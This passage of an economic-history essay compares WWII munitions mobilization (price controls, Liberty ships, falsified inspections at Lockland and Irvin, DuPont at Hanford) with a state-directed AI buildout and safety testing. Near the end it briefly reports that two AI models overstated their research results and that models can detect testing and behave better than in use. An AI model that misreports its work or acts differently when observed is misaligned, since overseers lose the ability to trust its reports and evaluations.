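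Twenty years may be generous for the building, because each generation of chips draws more power per rack and may need new cooling. The building's value also depends on demand for a data centre in that location. The power supply is the safest of the three, since a power station or transmission line can serve homes and factories if the AI demand never comes. A government that paid for it would also take on the risk that Sofi worries will otherwise fall on other electricity customers.

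If officials copied the wartime lease, a company would buy the building and the power supply, which would be worth more than the option price, and leave the government with old chips that had cost $5.6 billion and were worth $0.94 billion (see the option column). A lease could prevent this by requiring the company to buy everything or nothing, as Packard's did, but no company would pay $5.74 billion for a campus worth $2.92 billion. A better arrangement would resemble the one at Oak Ridge, where the company brings the machines and the government keeps the site and the power.

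## What the controls did to output and pace

American munitions output grew sevenfold between 1941 and 1944, while officials reviewed profits, froze prices, rationed metal and paid for most of the new factories. It is hard to tell from the totals whether those controls caused the surge, kept it orderly or held it back a little, because most of the other changes in those years would have raised output under almost any set of controls.

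### Orders, workers and plants

The largest change was that manufacturers had a guaranteed buyer in the government. Aircraft orders alone peaked at 10 percent of prewar GDP, according to *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023). Assured orders and government money for plants probably mattered more than any control on prices or profits. In the summer of 1940, when firms could count on neither the orders nor the money, they mostly refused to expand.

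Putting the unemployed to work explains less of the wartime rise in output than the fall in unemployment suggests. Higgs (1992) points out in *Wartime Prosperity?* that unemployment fell by 7.45 million between 1940 and 1944 while the armed forces grew by 10.87 million. War plants therefore had to hire teenagers, women who had not had paid jobs, retired people and workers from civilian trades. People also worked longer, with the average week in manufacturing rising 19%, from 38.1 hours to 45.2.

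Accounts differ on how much slack the economy had at the time of Pearl Harbor. Ilzetzki considers it close to full employment by then, while Gropman counts 5 million people still out of work at the end of 1941. Either way, the slack was gone long before output peaked in late 1943.

Much of the rest came from the civilian economy. Defence work, including military service, occupied 8.5 percent of the labour force in the 1941 fiscal year and 39.4 percent in 1943, by Higgs's figures, and real private investment fell by 64 percent between 1941 and 1943. The controls had their clearest effect on this diversion. A ban on new cars released steel and factories within weeks, without the government having to outbid every car buyer for them. Heavy war spending would eventually have drawn in many of the same resources at higher prices, so the controls probably changed the speed and cost of the diversion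 more than its final size.

### How much output really rose

Higgs doubts the totals themselves. National output adds up different goods using their prices, and during the war officials set or influenced most prices. Tanks were not sold on an open market, so their prices did not measure what anyone would willingly have paid for them. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounts, had worried about this at the time and produced several alternative series. Higgs compared them with the official series and added his own, which excludes all military spending.

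| How the series treats war production | Change in real output, 1941–44 |
|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 1990 estimate | +52% |
| Commerce Department, 1975 estimate | +37% |
| Kuznets, marking down overpriced weapons and leaving out soldiers' pay and keep | +11% |
| Kuznets, counting military goods only as additions to the capital stock | 0% |
| Higgs, leaving out all military spending | −12% |

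The last two rows are about whether Americans became better off, not how much the factories made. The gap between 52, 37 and 11 percent matters more for factory output, because it depends mainly on how an estimator values weapons and the armed forces. Higgs also argues that no total is meaningful when prices are controlled, but that objection would also undermine his own series, because civilian goods had controlled prices.

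Higgs accepts the counts of weapons, which avoid the problem. Munitions makers produced 297,000 aircraft and 86,338 tanks between mid-1940 and mid-1945. He concludes that the command economy worked in the narrow sense that it produced what the authorities demanded. Weapons output did surge, but the wartime growth of the whole economy is too uncertain to show that the controls made it more productive.

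### Liberty ships and the learning curve

The most famous evidence of wartime efficiency is the Liberty ship, a cargo vessel that American yards built to one standard design. The first, the *Patrick Henry*, took about eight months from keel-laying to delivery in 1941. By the middle of the war the average had fallen to about six weeks. In November 1942 a yard in Richmond, California, launched the *Robert E. Peary* less than five days after laying its keel, though this was a publicity exercise that used sections prepared beforehand.

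Labour hours per ship measure efficiency better than building time, which a yard can shorten by putting more people on a ship or by assembling large sections away from the slipway. Labour hours also fell. Allan Searle of the Bureau of Labor Statistics found in 1945 that the hours needed per ship dropped by 12 to 24 percent each time a yard doubled the number it had built. At 20 percent, a yard that needed a million hours for its tenth ship would need 512,000 for its eightieth. Economists called this *learning by doing* and built theories of growth on it.

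In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Peter Thompson (1997) used archival records to check what else had changed at Calship, one of the largest yards. He found that output per worker rose along with the amount of machinery each worker had, while quality fell, as measured by the chance that a hull would develop serious fractures. He concluded that more machinery and lower quality, together with new production methods and fuller use of the yard, accounted for "virtually all" of the gain in output per worker. In a 2001 article, he still attributed a large part of the apparent learning to added capital, but left experience a substantial role.

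If Thompson is right about the machinery, much of the credit given to workers' experience belongs to whoever paid for the cranes and welding equipment, which in the emergency yards was mostly the government. This is evidence for public financing of plants, but it doesn't show what effect the fees had. The Maritime Commission used broadly similar terms across the emergency yards, paying costs plus a fee that varied with speed and labour hours, so a study would need to compare yards on different terms to measure that effect.

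### Aircraft plants under pressure

Ilzetzki tried to fix another weakness in the learning studies. The government preferred to place orders with plants that were improving quickly, so rising productivity could have led to large orders rather than the other way around. He therefore looked for orders that were unrelated to how well a particular plant was doing.

Ilzetzki's data come from monthly reports that every aircraft maker sent to the Army Air Forces. They cover 61 plants and 83 models, and give the hours of direct labour that went into the last aircraft of each model delivered that month. Military strategy determined whether the country needed more bombers or more fighters, so Ilzetzki estimated demand for each production line from the output of all other plants making the same broad type. If generals wanted more heavy bombers, every bomber line got more orders, whether or not it was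 efficient.

Ilzetzki found that an extra 1 percent of demand raised a line's productivity by about a third of a percent, after adjusting for how intensively the plant used its capital. The gain over the following year was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants already running near their limits at the start of the war. He calls this "learning by necessity", because managers there had little room left to add shifts or overtime and so had more to gain from finding a better way of working. The busiest plants moved about 10 percent of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months of a jump in demand, and they held absenteeism down better than other plants did.

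When strategy favoured bombers, bomber lines may also have got better priority ratings, more machine tools and more attention from government engineers. Some of what he measures could be due to that help rather than to the pressure of orders.

The study weakens the view that cost-plus contracts made firms indifferent to efficiency. Productivity rose even though most of these plants worked for a fixed fee, the law capped the margin at 4 percent by the end of the war, and officials then renegotiated many of the contracts. But all the plants faced roughly the same terms, so the study can't show whether they would have improved faster on fixed prices. It also provides no evidence on price ceilings, because the aircraft makers and their suppliers were exempt from them.

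### Whether manufacturing became less productive

The economic historian Alexander Field thinks the war made American factories as a whole less efficient. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, compares 1941 with 1948, two years when the economy was mainly serving civilians. He measures *total factor productivity*, the output that manufacturers got from a given combination of labour and capital. His formula subtracts the growth of the inputs from the growth of output, with a weight of 0.7 on labour and 0.3 on capital:

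1.98 − (0.7 × 1.94) − (0.3 × 6.75) = −1.40 percent a year

Output and hours both grew by a little under 2 percent a year, so output per hour hardly changed. Total factor productivity fell because capital grew much faster. *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field 2018), which gave an earlier version of the estimate, put the decline at only 0.55 percent a year because it counted privately owned capital and left out the government's plants. The larger estimate therefore depends heavily on how useful those plants still were in 1948. A half-idle factory equipped to make bombers lowers measured productivity even if its former workers kept their skills.

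Robert Gordon, an economist of American growth, holds the opposite view. He calls the war an economic miracle that left industry permanently more efficient, arguing that "people do not forget". Field replies that people mostly learned to build particular weapons, which they soon stopped building. In *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, Hugh Rockoff, the historian of price controls, calls Field's book persuasive, but Gordon remains unconvinced.

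Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that productivity fell faster during the war itself, by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945. The second figure would leave factories almost a fifth less productive at the end of the war than before it. He trusts these wartime figures less because there was no market to establish what new weapons were worth relative to old ones. The B-29, for example, cost about three times as much as the B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, bomber makers were as productive as before, but if it was worth two, each dollar bought a third less bomber. Commerce Department economists assumed that munitions prices were flat.

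Field and Ilzetzki can both be right. Ilzetzki measured the steady fall in hours per aircraft while a line kept making one model. Each change of product pushed a factory's hours back up, and the war forced thousands of such changes at once. Field also attributes the decline in productivity to the loss of raw materials to Japan and the shortages of 1942, when firms hoarded supplies and production kept stopping and starting. Price ceilings and overused priority ratings encouraged hoarding, so the controls contributed to that part of the decline. Without ceilings, though, firms expecting higher prices would also have stocked up.

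### What nobody has measured about profit limits

No study appears to isolate the effect of renegotiation on output. Ilzetzki, Thompson, Field and Higgs all study firms or totals that faced the same profit rules, and those rules came in at the same time as the orders. Renegotiation also began in the same spring as the price freeze, and the excess profits tax took most of the same money.

A change in the law offers one possible test. Congress raised the exemption for small firms from $100,000 to $500,000 in war sales, so firms between those amounts faced review for 1942 but not for later years. A researcher with access to company records could compare their output and costs with those of slightly larger firms that stayed under review. The results would apply to makers of small parts and might not hold for Boeing or Bethlehem Steel.

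The evidence that profit limits caused delays comes from 1940, before renegotiation existed, when the percentage cap and the tax rules helped to hold up aircraft contracts. Companies knew the cap before signing, whereas renegotiation boards ruled on profits long after work had started. The later surge shows that output could grow very fast when profits were reviewed afterwards, but not whether it would have grown a little faster or slower without the review.

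### From the 1940 orders to the 1943 peak

Mobilization peaked in November 1943, 42 months after Roosevelt's call for 50,000 aircraft. By Field's count, barely 5 percent of the real defence spending of 1940–45 had taken place by December 1941, 19 months after the call, and factories had finished only one in twelve of the aircraft they would build.

Part of the wait was the time it took to build factories and bring them to full output. Ford, one of the country's best mass producers, began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in spring 1941, with the government paying. The plant completed its first B-24 in autumn 1942. Although it made only one product, it didn't reach its target of a bomber an hour until 1944, nearly three years after construction began. Manufacturers also had to design tools, train workers and cope with changing specifications.

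Part of the wait was political, since carmakers kept making cars until early 1942. Poor coordination explains another part, though nobody seems to have measured how much. The new quotas for steel, copper and aluminium took full effect only in July 1943, four months before output peaked. Plants begun in 1941 and 1942 were reaching full speed around the same time, so annual output figures can't separate their effect from that of the quotas.

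Munitions output in 1942 was a little over $30 billion. If shortages and muddled priorities had reduced output by a fifth of what the factories could otherwise have made that year, the loss would have been roughly $8 billion, which industry produced in about six or seven weeks at the 1944 rate. By this rough calculation, even a serious failure of coordination in 1942 would have delayed production less than the slow start before Pearl Harbor did, though weapons missing in 1942 mattered more to the fighting than extra weapons in 1944.

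Officials also caused delay by ordering more than the country could make. In the autumn of 1942, the military trimmed its 1943 programme after economists at the War Production Board, including Kuznets, argued that the programme was impossible. Ratings and quotas could not work until somebody had added up the claims. But such estimates can be wrong. Kuznets and his colleague Robert Nathan had earlier judged that the country could not build 50,000 aircraft, and in 1944 it built nearly twice that number.

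### How large a national AI project could get

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) of the research group Epoch AI tried to estimate what a state-directed buildout could do for a single AI model. They assumed that the government would pool private companies' chips and spend the same share of GDP as the Apollo programme did at its peak, which is 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion a year.

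AI researchers measure training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Berg and Ho estimated that three years of such spending could deliver about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if every chip worked on one run for 100 days. That is about 10,000 times the computing that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and around two years ahead of the existing trend. The chips would be equivalent to 27 million of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip from 2022, and would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could find the power by using the Defense Production Act to give priority to gas plants already on order.

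Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending for 2026 of about three times the Apollo figure, although not all of it is for AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative world sales at the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, after roughly tripling that year. If the total tripled again in 2026, it passed 27 million some time ago. Government spending on the scale of Apollo would no longer make much difference to the total.

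Pooling computing power might still speed up frontier AI development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about 11 percent of the chips then in operation. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta together had perhaps 40 percent. A single project with all of those chips would have nearly four times OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI's own supply had been growing about fourfold a year, so merging the five would gain the leader about one year. Berg and Ho reached a similar figure using a different method.

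That year would be a one-time gain with serious drawbacks. The labs use much of their computing to serve customers, so a project that put every chip into training would have to switch off ChatGPT and Claude for 100 days. The labs also use different hardware. Anthropic runs on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, while xAI uses mainly Nvidia's. Moving everyone onto one system would be the kind of sudden product change that Field blames for falling productivity in 1942. Berg and Ho add that very large runs need trial runs first, which take time no matter how many chips are available.

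The market already moves computing power towards the labs that want it most. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's first large data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of its second.

### How long a data centre takes

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks them with satellite images and permits. The first 147-megawatt phase of OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was running in 13 months.

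Ordinary projects are slower. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *The Compute Coalition*, estimate the time from approval to first operation at 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude the search for a site and the year or so that a 100-megawatt centre needs after opening to reach full capacity. An American project therefore takes about three years from approval to full capacity, roughly as long as Willow Run needed.

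They also modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt American data centre, worth about $10 billion over its life, to see what hurts such a project most.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| First-year tax write-off for equipment ends | $61 million |

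The modern write-off, which descends from the five-year write-off that helped to start factories in 1940, is worth about a sixth as much as opening six months sooner. The exact sums depend on many assumptions about prices and demand, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues say, but the ranking is informative.

### Power, chips and memory

In mid-2026, power was the main cause of delay for individual projects. New American generating projects above 20 megawatts that got approval to connect to the grid in 2024 had typically waited 30 months for it. Those that started operating that year had typically taken 35 months after approval to do so, compared with 11 months in 2007. Many developers install gas turbines on site, which can save a year or more, but large turbines are as hard to get as transformers, and GE Vernova has sold out through 2028.

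Power may not be the only limit. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. A shortage of chips could cause that, but so could a shortage of powered buildings to put them in. The steep rise in memory prices suggests that chips are scarce too. Relieving either shortage alone would add less computing capacity than its advocates expect. A faster grid connection helps the company that gets it, but if chips are short across the industry, some of the chips it installs would otherwise have gone to a rival's data centre.

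Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in computing lengthens the time between starting a project and using it. Investors also prefer to build a little and see what it earns before deciding whether to build more. A firm government order could remove that wait, as it did for aircraft makers, but only if the government were willing to bear the losses from weak demand.

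### Faster research

A lab can speed up with the same chips by getting more out of its experiments, and AI systems now do a growing part of this work. The testing group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That length was about one hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly software problems with answers that a computer can check.

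*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a different skill, choosing what to try, by giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. Efficiency on this measure had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

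Models do much worse at inventing something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to find a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results. Today's models seem very good at searching within a problem that somebody has set up, but much worse at coming up with new ideas.

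These efficiency gains still matter a great deal for pace. If efficiency on tasks like those in *TasteVal* doubled only once a year from now on, it would quadruple in the two years it takes to build a data centre. A merger of five labs would multiply the leader's chips by about the same factor. The two gains are not interchangeable, because experiments are only one use of computing. But a government that judged the pace of AI by counting data centres, as Washington once counted aircraft, would miss a large part of it.

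### Where direction could add speed

Permits and grid connections are the best candidates, because public bodies cause much of the delay and could remove it without taking anything from another builder. In the Emirates, officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that cutting American timelines by nine months would make the United States the most attractive of the ten countries they studied. The federal government can't simply order this, because states and regional grid operators control many of the steps. Faster grid studies would help everyone in the queue, while a rated order only moves the wait to someone else.

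Assured demand could help where suppliers fear a bust. Turbine and transformer makers have full order books, but a new production line pays off only if orders continue for years. Wartime purchase commitments for machine tools dealt with that fear at very little cost. Chip designers and cloud companies, by contrast, are already spending as fast as they can get parts and power, so another large customer would mostly push up prices. Ilzetzki's results also suggest that more demand would help them little, because pressure made the aircraft plants inventive and AI companies are already under that kind of pressure.

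Decisions would probably slow down wherever officials had to approve designs. Nvidia releases a new leading chip every year, so a specification fixed at approval would be two generations old by the time an average American data centre opened. From the middle of the war, the armed services froze a bomber's design for a production run and modified the finished aircraft afterwards, but nobody can refit an AI chip.

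According to IFP, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 people working at the leading AI companies urged Washington in July 2026 to develop the means to slow, or "pace", automated AI research by coordinating with other countries. IFP's own recommendations combine that aim with ensuring that companies can build data centres in America. Wartime officials stopped carmaking far faster than they got Willow Run to full speed. But anyone could see whether a car factory was still making cars. An AI lab can run research on the same chips that serve its customers, and an inspector would need access to its computing records to tell the difference.

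## Safety and quality under production pressure

A factory can raise its output by skipping inspections or by wearing out its workers, and neither shows up in a count of finished aircraft. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded injuries throughout the war, and senators, naval officers and prosecutors investigated defective goods.

### Injuries in the factories

The Bureau counted an injury as disabling if it killed a worker, did permanent damage or kept the worker off the job beyond the day it happened. Manufacturing had 14.9 such injuries per million hours worked in 1939. The rate rose to 20.0 in 1943 and fell to 18.4 in 1944, according to *Work Injuries in the United States During 1944* (Kossoris 1945). It was 18.6 in 1945.

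The Bureau also kept an index that compared the same plants from one year to the next and separated injuries by severity.

| Year | Injuries per million hours | All injuries (1926 = 100) | Deaths and permanent total disability (1926 = 100) | Permanent partial disability (1926 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 14.9 | 73.4 | 71.4 | 80.7 |
| 1940 | 15.3 | 75.3 | 71.4 | 84.8 |
| 1941 | 18.1 | 85.8 | 80.3 | 93.7 |
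| 1942 | 19.9 | 93.5 | 70.7 | 83.4 |
| 1943 | 20.0 | 94.4 | 70.7 | 83.4 |
| 1944 | 18.4 | 88.3 | 62.8 | 75.4 |

On the index, injuries per hour rose 29 percent between 1939 and 1943, but the worst injuries became no more common. Almost all of the increase came from temporary injuries, which in 1944 kept workers at home for 17 days on average. Some of the increase may reflect better record-keeping, since a plant can overlook a minor injury more easily than a death.

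The largest yearly jump in injuries, 14 percent, came in 1941, mostly before the United States entered the war. Factories were hiring fastest then, and new workers get hurt more often than experienced ones. Long hours also contributed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours of Work and Output* (1947), a study of individual plants, found that longer schedules generally raised the number of injuries per hour as well as the total. But the Bureau's *Work Injuries in the United States During 1948* (1950) showed that three years after the war, most injury rates were still well above those of 1938–40, so wartime pressure can't be the whole explanation.

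The clearest improvement was in shipbuilding, where the injury rate fell from 33.1 in 1942 to 31.5 in 1943 and 23.6 in 1944. Kossoris gives most of the credit to the accident-prevention work of the Maritime Commission, which had set minimum safety standards for the yards with the Navy in early 1943. The Commission was reimbursing most of its emergency yards' costs, so it was in effect also paying for the safety staff.

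The national total is a weaker sign of progress. Disabling injuries in all industries fell by 183,600 in 1944, and Kossoris calls this an actual improvement because employment fell by much less. But construction, which had nearly stopped, accounted for 160,500 of the drop. Outside construction, the total fell by about 1 percent.

Kossoris also cites the explosives industry as proof that precautions can make dangerous work safe, since its injury rate was only 5.3 in both 1943 and 1944. But the low rate is poor evidence of safety because the injuries were unusually severe. In explosives, 2.7 percent of injuries killed or totally disabled the worker, compared with 0.5 percent across manufacturing. Multiplying each injury rate by the share of severe injuries gives explosives workers a risk of death or total disability about 50 percent higher than the average factory worker's.

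### Whether war work was more dangerous than combat

The National Park Service's *Hazards on the Home Front* repeats a claim by the historian Andrew Kersten that defence jobs could be more dangerous than the front lines. Raw counts give the claim some support, since more than 2 million Americans were injured at work each year, while about 670,000 were wounded in the whole war.

The injury total covers every occupation, and 95 percent of the cases were temporary. Of the 15,900 people killed at work in 1944, only 2,900 were in manufacturing and 4,800 in farming, where the data were fragmentary. With about 17 million people in manufacturing, a factory worker's chance of dying on the job was around one in 6,000 a year, or one in 1,500 over four years. About 405,000 of the 16 million who served in the armed forces died, or one in 40, and the risk was much higher for those who fought.

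Wartime publicity used a running total, which made the comparison look more convincing. More Americans had probably died at work than in uniform between Pearl Harbor and the end of 1943, because the largest land campaigns had not begun. Some civilian jobs were also very dangerous, although the claim is wrong for defence workers in general. Dockworkers who loaded ships had 88.1 disabling injuries per million hours in 1944, which gave a full-time worker about a one in five chance of a disabling injury that year.

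### Ships that cracked

American yards welded the hulls of Liberty ships and other emergency vessels because welding took less labour than riveting. A crack in a riveted hull usually stops at the edge of a plate, but the plates of a welded hull form one continuous piece of steel, so a crack can run right across the ship.

In January 1943, the tanker *Schenectady* broke in two in calm water at its dock in Portland, Oregon. TWI, a British welding research institute, puts the calculated deck stress at 68 newtons per square millimetre, far below what ordinary ship steel can bear. Investigators partly blamed poor welding. Steel of the same quality had performed adequately in riveted ships.

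A Navy board investigating the problem reported in 1946 on 4,694 welded merchant ships, including about 2,700 Liberties as well as tankers and other types. By TWI's account, 970 of them, about one in five, had developed fractures. Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* instead cites the board's finding that only 25 ships suffered a complete fracture of the main deck or bottom, with eight of those lost at sea and 26 people killed. Both figures are right, but the fracture rate better reflects how well the ships were made, and the 26 deaths in a fleet that size better reflect the harm the defects caused.

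The board blamed a combination of sharp notches in the structure, which concentrated stress, and steel that was prone to crack at notches in the temperatures at which the ships sailed. On the Liberty ships, the square corners of the cargo hatches were such notches. Yards later rounded the corners and riveted straps along the hull to stop cracks from spreading.

Haste made the fracture problem worse. In one class of tanker, half of the fractures began in welds unrelated to any design flaw, which fits Thompson's finding that quality at Calship fell as output per worker rose. Since the yards' fees depended partly on speed, a yard that took extra care over welding could earn less. But the yards did not choose the square hatches or the grade of steel, so a slower yard on any contract would have built the same notches into the same steel. Inspectors at the time tested steel for strength and chemical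 content, which would not have revealed that a plate turned brittle in the cold.

### Engines at Lockland

Wright Aeronautical, a subsidiary of the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, built engines for the B-25 bomber and the Navy's torpedo planes at a huge government-financed plant in Lockland, near Cincinnati. In January 1943 several Army inspectors there complained to Harry Truman's Senate committee, which was investigating waste and fraud in war production. The Army and the company looked into the complaints and found little wrong. The senators then took 1,300 pages of testimony.

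That July, Time's *Truman v. a Giant* reported the committee's findings that Wright had falsified tests, forged inspection reports and destroyed records. The committee also found that more than a quarter of the engines had at least one major part fail during a three-hour test run, and that the Army had transferred inspectors who refused to accept bad material. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*, an inspector who objected to rough bearings was told that in wartime "we couldn't be too choosey". Some Army officials called it insubordination when inspectors wrote to senators.

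The underlying cause of the trouble was the "A" inspection rating the Army had given Lockland, which left inspection mainly to the company, with a small Army staff making spot checks. A highly regarded inspector ran the company's checks when Lockland earned the rating, but he left shortly afterwards. The Army kept the rating until 22 April 1943, when it cut it to "B" and doubled the time each engine had to run before delivery. When inspectors rechecked the spare parts, they found about 30 percent outside blueprint tolerances.

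Lockland's output collapsed, with 1,481 engines completed in April against a target of 1,800, and 829 in May against 1,700. The shortfall for those two months alone would have powered almost 600 B-25s, which needed two engines each. Time magazine later put the fall from the March peak at 85 percent. The Navy was flying the same engines in the Pacific, and its Bureau of Aeronautics complained that the loss was out of proportion to the irregularities.

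It remains in dispute whether many bad engines reached the front. Lieutenant General William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who led the Army's inquiry, found careless inspection but no proof that many defective engines had been shipped. The committee called this wishful thinking. Air Technical Service Command's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation* (1945) reports that engines from the suspect months averaged 669 flying hours, and judges them satisfactory. The Command belonged to the service under criticism, so its verdict deserves some caution, but flying hours are hard to fake on that scale. Most of the engines were probably good enough, although nobody could have known that from Wright's paperwork.

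In April 1944 a court-martial convicted three Army officers of neglecting their inspection duties and sentenced them to dismissal, subject to review. It cleared them of conspiracy and of lying to the senators. The Cincinnati Enquirer (1944) reported that company technicians had admitted falsifying laboratory tests on a supervisor's orders, and that a civilian adviser to the Air Forces had lost his job after company officials wined and dined him.

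The investigators complained about inspection and said little about the fee. The Army judged Lockland by the engines it delivered, and its inspectors answered to officers who needed those engines.

### Steel tests at the Irvin Works

In March 1943, employees of Carnegie-Illinois, a U.S. Steel subsidiary, told the Truman Committee that its Irvin Works near Pittsburgh had faked strength tests and chemical analyses on ship plate for the Navy, the Maritime Commission and the Allies. *U.S. Steel Tests* (Grey River Argus, 1943) quotes the company's president, J. Lester Perry, as saying that a few individuals honestly believed the plates would meet the requirements and "grew lax under the pressure of heavy production".

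The committee's 1943 reports, *Investigation of national defense program*, include a short one on the "faking of inspections" at the company. A grand jury then indicted Carnegie-Illinois, partly for destroying test records on the night of 17 March, according to *Steel Company Charged*, a news report from that May.

The case failed a year later. According to Carnegie-Illinois Steel, the judge ordered an acquittal on the charge about the records because nothing connected the company with their destruction, and the jury acquitted it on the rest. Perry said the trial showed that the steel was sound and any errors in the reports were minor. This is the company's own account. A sound plate can still have a false test report, and a buyer who has only the report cannot tell a sound plate from a bad one.

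Steel mills worked under very different contract terms from shipyards, selling plate by the ton under a price ceiling. If a batch failed its test, the mill had to scrap it or sell it as a cheaper product, and it could not raise its price to cover the loss. Passing the batch anyway cost the mill nothing. The mill also ran the tests, so the people recording the results stood to lose from a failure.

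Allegations of cheating on quality inspections predate price control. A memorandum to the Truman Committee, *Investigation of Carnegie Steel Company by House Naval Affairs Committee*, describes an 1894 inquiry into armour plate. The charges included systematic false reports to government inspectors and secret treatment of test specimens.

### DuPont at Hanford

In late 1942 General Groves asked DuPont, the country's leading chemical company, to build and run the plant that would make plutonium for the atomic bomb. DuPont did not want the job. Nobody had built a production reactor, the company's engineers doubted the process would work, and no insurer could have priced the risk. DuPont was also wary because the Nye hearings of the 1930s had portrayed it as a "merchant of death."

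DuPont accepted on unusual terms. The government would repay every cost, add a fee of one dollar, and cover DuPont's losses and any damages it might owe to others. DuPont would take no patents. Groves recalled in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962) that when the contract ended early, auditors asked DuPont to return 33 cents.

The physicists' design for the reactor called for about 1,500 tubes to hold the uranium. DuPont's engineers wanted a margin for the unexpected, so they added tubes in the corners of the graphite block, for a total of 2,004. Some of the physicists, who were in a hurry to beat Germany, found the company maddeningly slow and conservative. The first reactor started up in September 1944 and shut itself down within a day or so. Xenon-135, a product of the reaction, was absorbing the neutrons that kept it going. The operators overcame the effect by loading uranium into the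 extra tubes, and the reactor reached full power in February 1945. Without the spare tubes, they might have had to rebuild it.

DuPont had been making explosives since 1802 and designed cautiously under every kind of contract, so this contract may not explain the additional tubes, even though the Army paid for them and DuPont could not earn more by building a cheaper reactor. DuPont was also in an unusually strong position because Groves had no comparable firm to turn to.

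DuPont, working on the same terms, was much less careful about the air. To extract plutonium, workers dissolved the used fuel in acid, which released radioactive iodine. Most of the iodine decays if the fuel sits for a few months first, but the bomb programme could not wait that long. Between 1944 and 1947 the Hanford plants released roughly 685,000 curies of iodine-131, by a later government-funded estimate, compared with perhaps 20 from the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. General Electric took over the plants from DuPont in 1946. People living downwind learned of the releases in 1986, when the Energy Department published thousands of pages of old records.

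They sued the former contractors. The government honored the indemnity and paid the companies' legal costs. The last cases settled in 2015, about 70 years after most of the releases.

### Whether cost-plus terms bought caution

| | Who lost if work slowed for safety | Who checked the work | Who bore the loss from a failure | How the problem came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welded ships | The yard, through a smaller fee | Government and ship-classification inspectors | Crews, and the government as owner | A tanker broke in two in harbour |
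| Lockland engines | The company and the Army, which both missed their targets | The company, with Army spot checks | Aircrews | Inspectors wrote to senators |
| Irvin steel | The mill, which had to scrap the plate | The mill | Its customers | Employees testified |
| Hanford | The government | DuPont and the Army | The government, and people downwind | A reactor stopped; the government published the records 40 years later |

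The safety argument for cost-plus terms is that a contractor loses nothing by being careful if the state pays for extra time, spare parts and safety engineers. The spare tubes at Hanford fit this argument, as does the contrast with Irvin, where the seller bore the whole cost of a failed test.

The shipyards fit this pattern less well. In 1942 the Maritime Commission was already reimbursing their costs, yet their injury rate was well above the manufacturing average. The rate fell after the government, as their customer, set safety standards and sent people to enforce them. Reimbursement made this safety campaign easier to carry out, but the yards had not started one themselves.

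The disaster at Port Chicago, California, is even harder to blame on profit, because the Navy ran the loading itself and no contractor's margin was at stake. The pressure came entirely from the schedule. Officers raced their loading crews against each other and posted the tonnages. In July 1944 the ammunition exploded and killed 320 people, most of them Black sailors who had received almost no training in handling explosives.

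Hanford suggests that reimbursement pays for the caution the customer wants. DuPont was most cautious with the reactor, where a failure would have stopped production, so care also protected the schedule. Waiting for the iodine to decay would have delayed the bomb, and the people harmed by its release did not know about it. If the customer wants the product by a certain date, somebody else has to insist on protecting outsiders.

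### Paying an AI lab to test

A government that commissioned a frontier model could list safety testing as an allowable cost. If the $5.6 billion of computing equipment in Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus lost 30 percent of its value in the first year, holding a model back for two months would cost at most about $280 million in depreciation. The government would cover all of this under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract. The lab would pay $56 million under an incentive contract that made it bear 20 percent of added costs, and the full amount under a fixed-price contract. The real cost would be lower, since the lab could use the chips for other work during testing.

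For a commercial lab, though, ageing chips are only a small part of the loss from delay. The larger loss is customers who move to a rival that releases first, and no contract compensates for that. Cost-plus terms could allow for caution on a model built only for the government, but the leading labs sell the same model to everyone. Even on a government-only model, a fee that rose with early delivery, as the shipyards' did, would discourage caution.

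Tests also have to measure the right thing. Honest inspectors passed brittle steel for welded ships because the specification had been written for riveted ones. Tests that worked for chatbots could miss the dangers of *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Unlike an engine, a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use.

### Who employs the inspector

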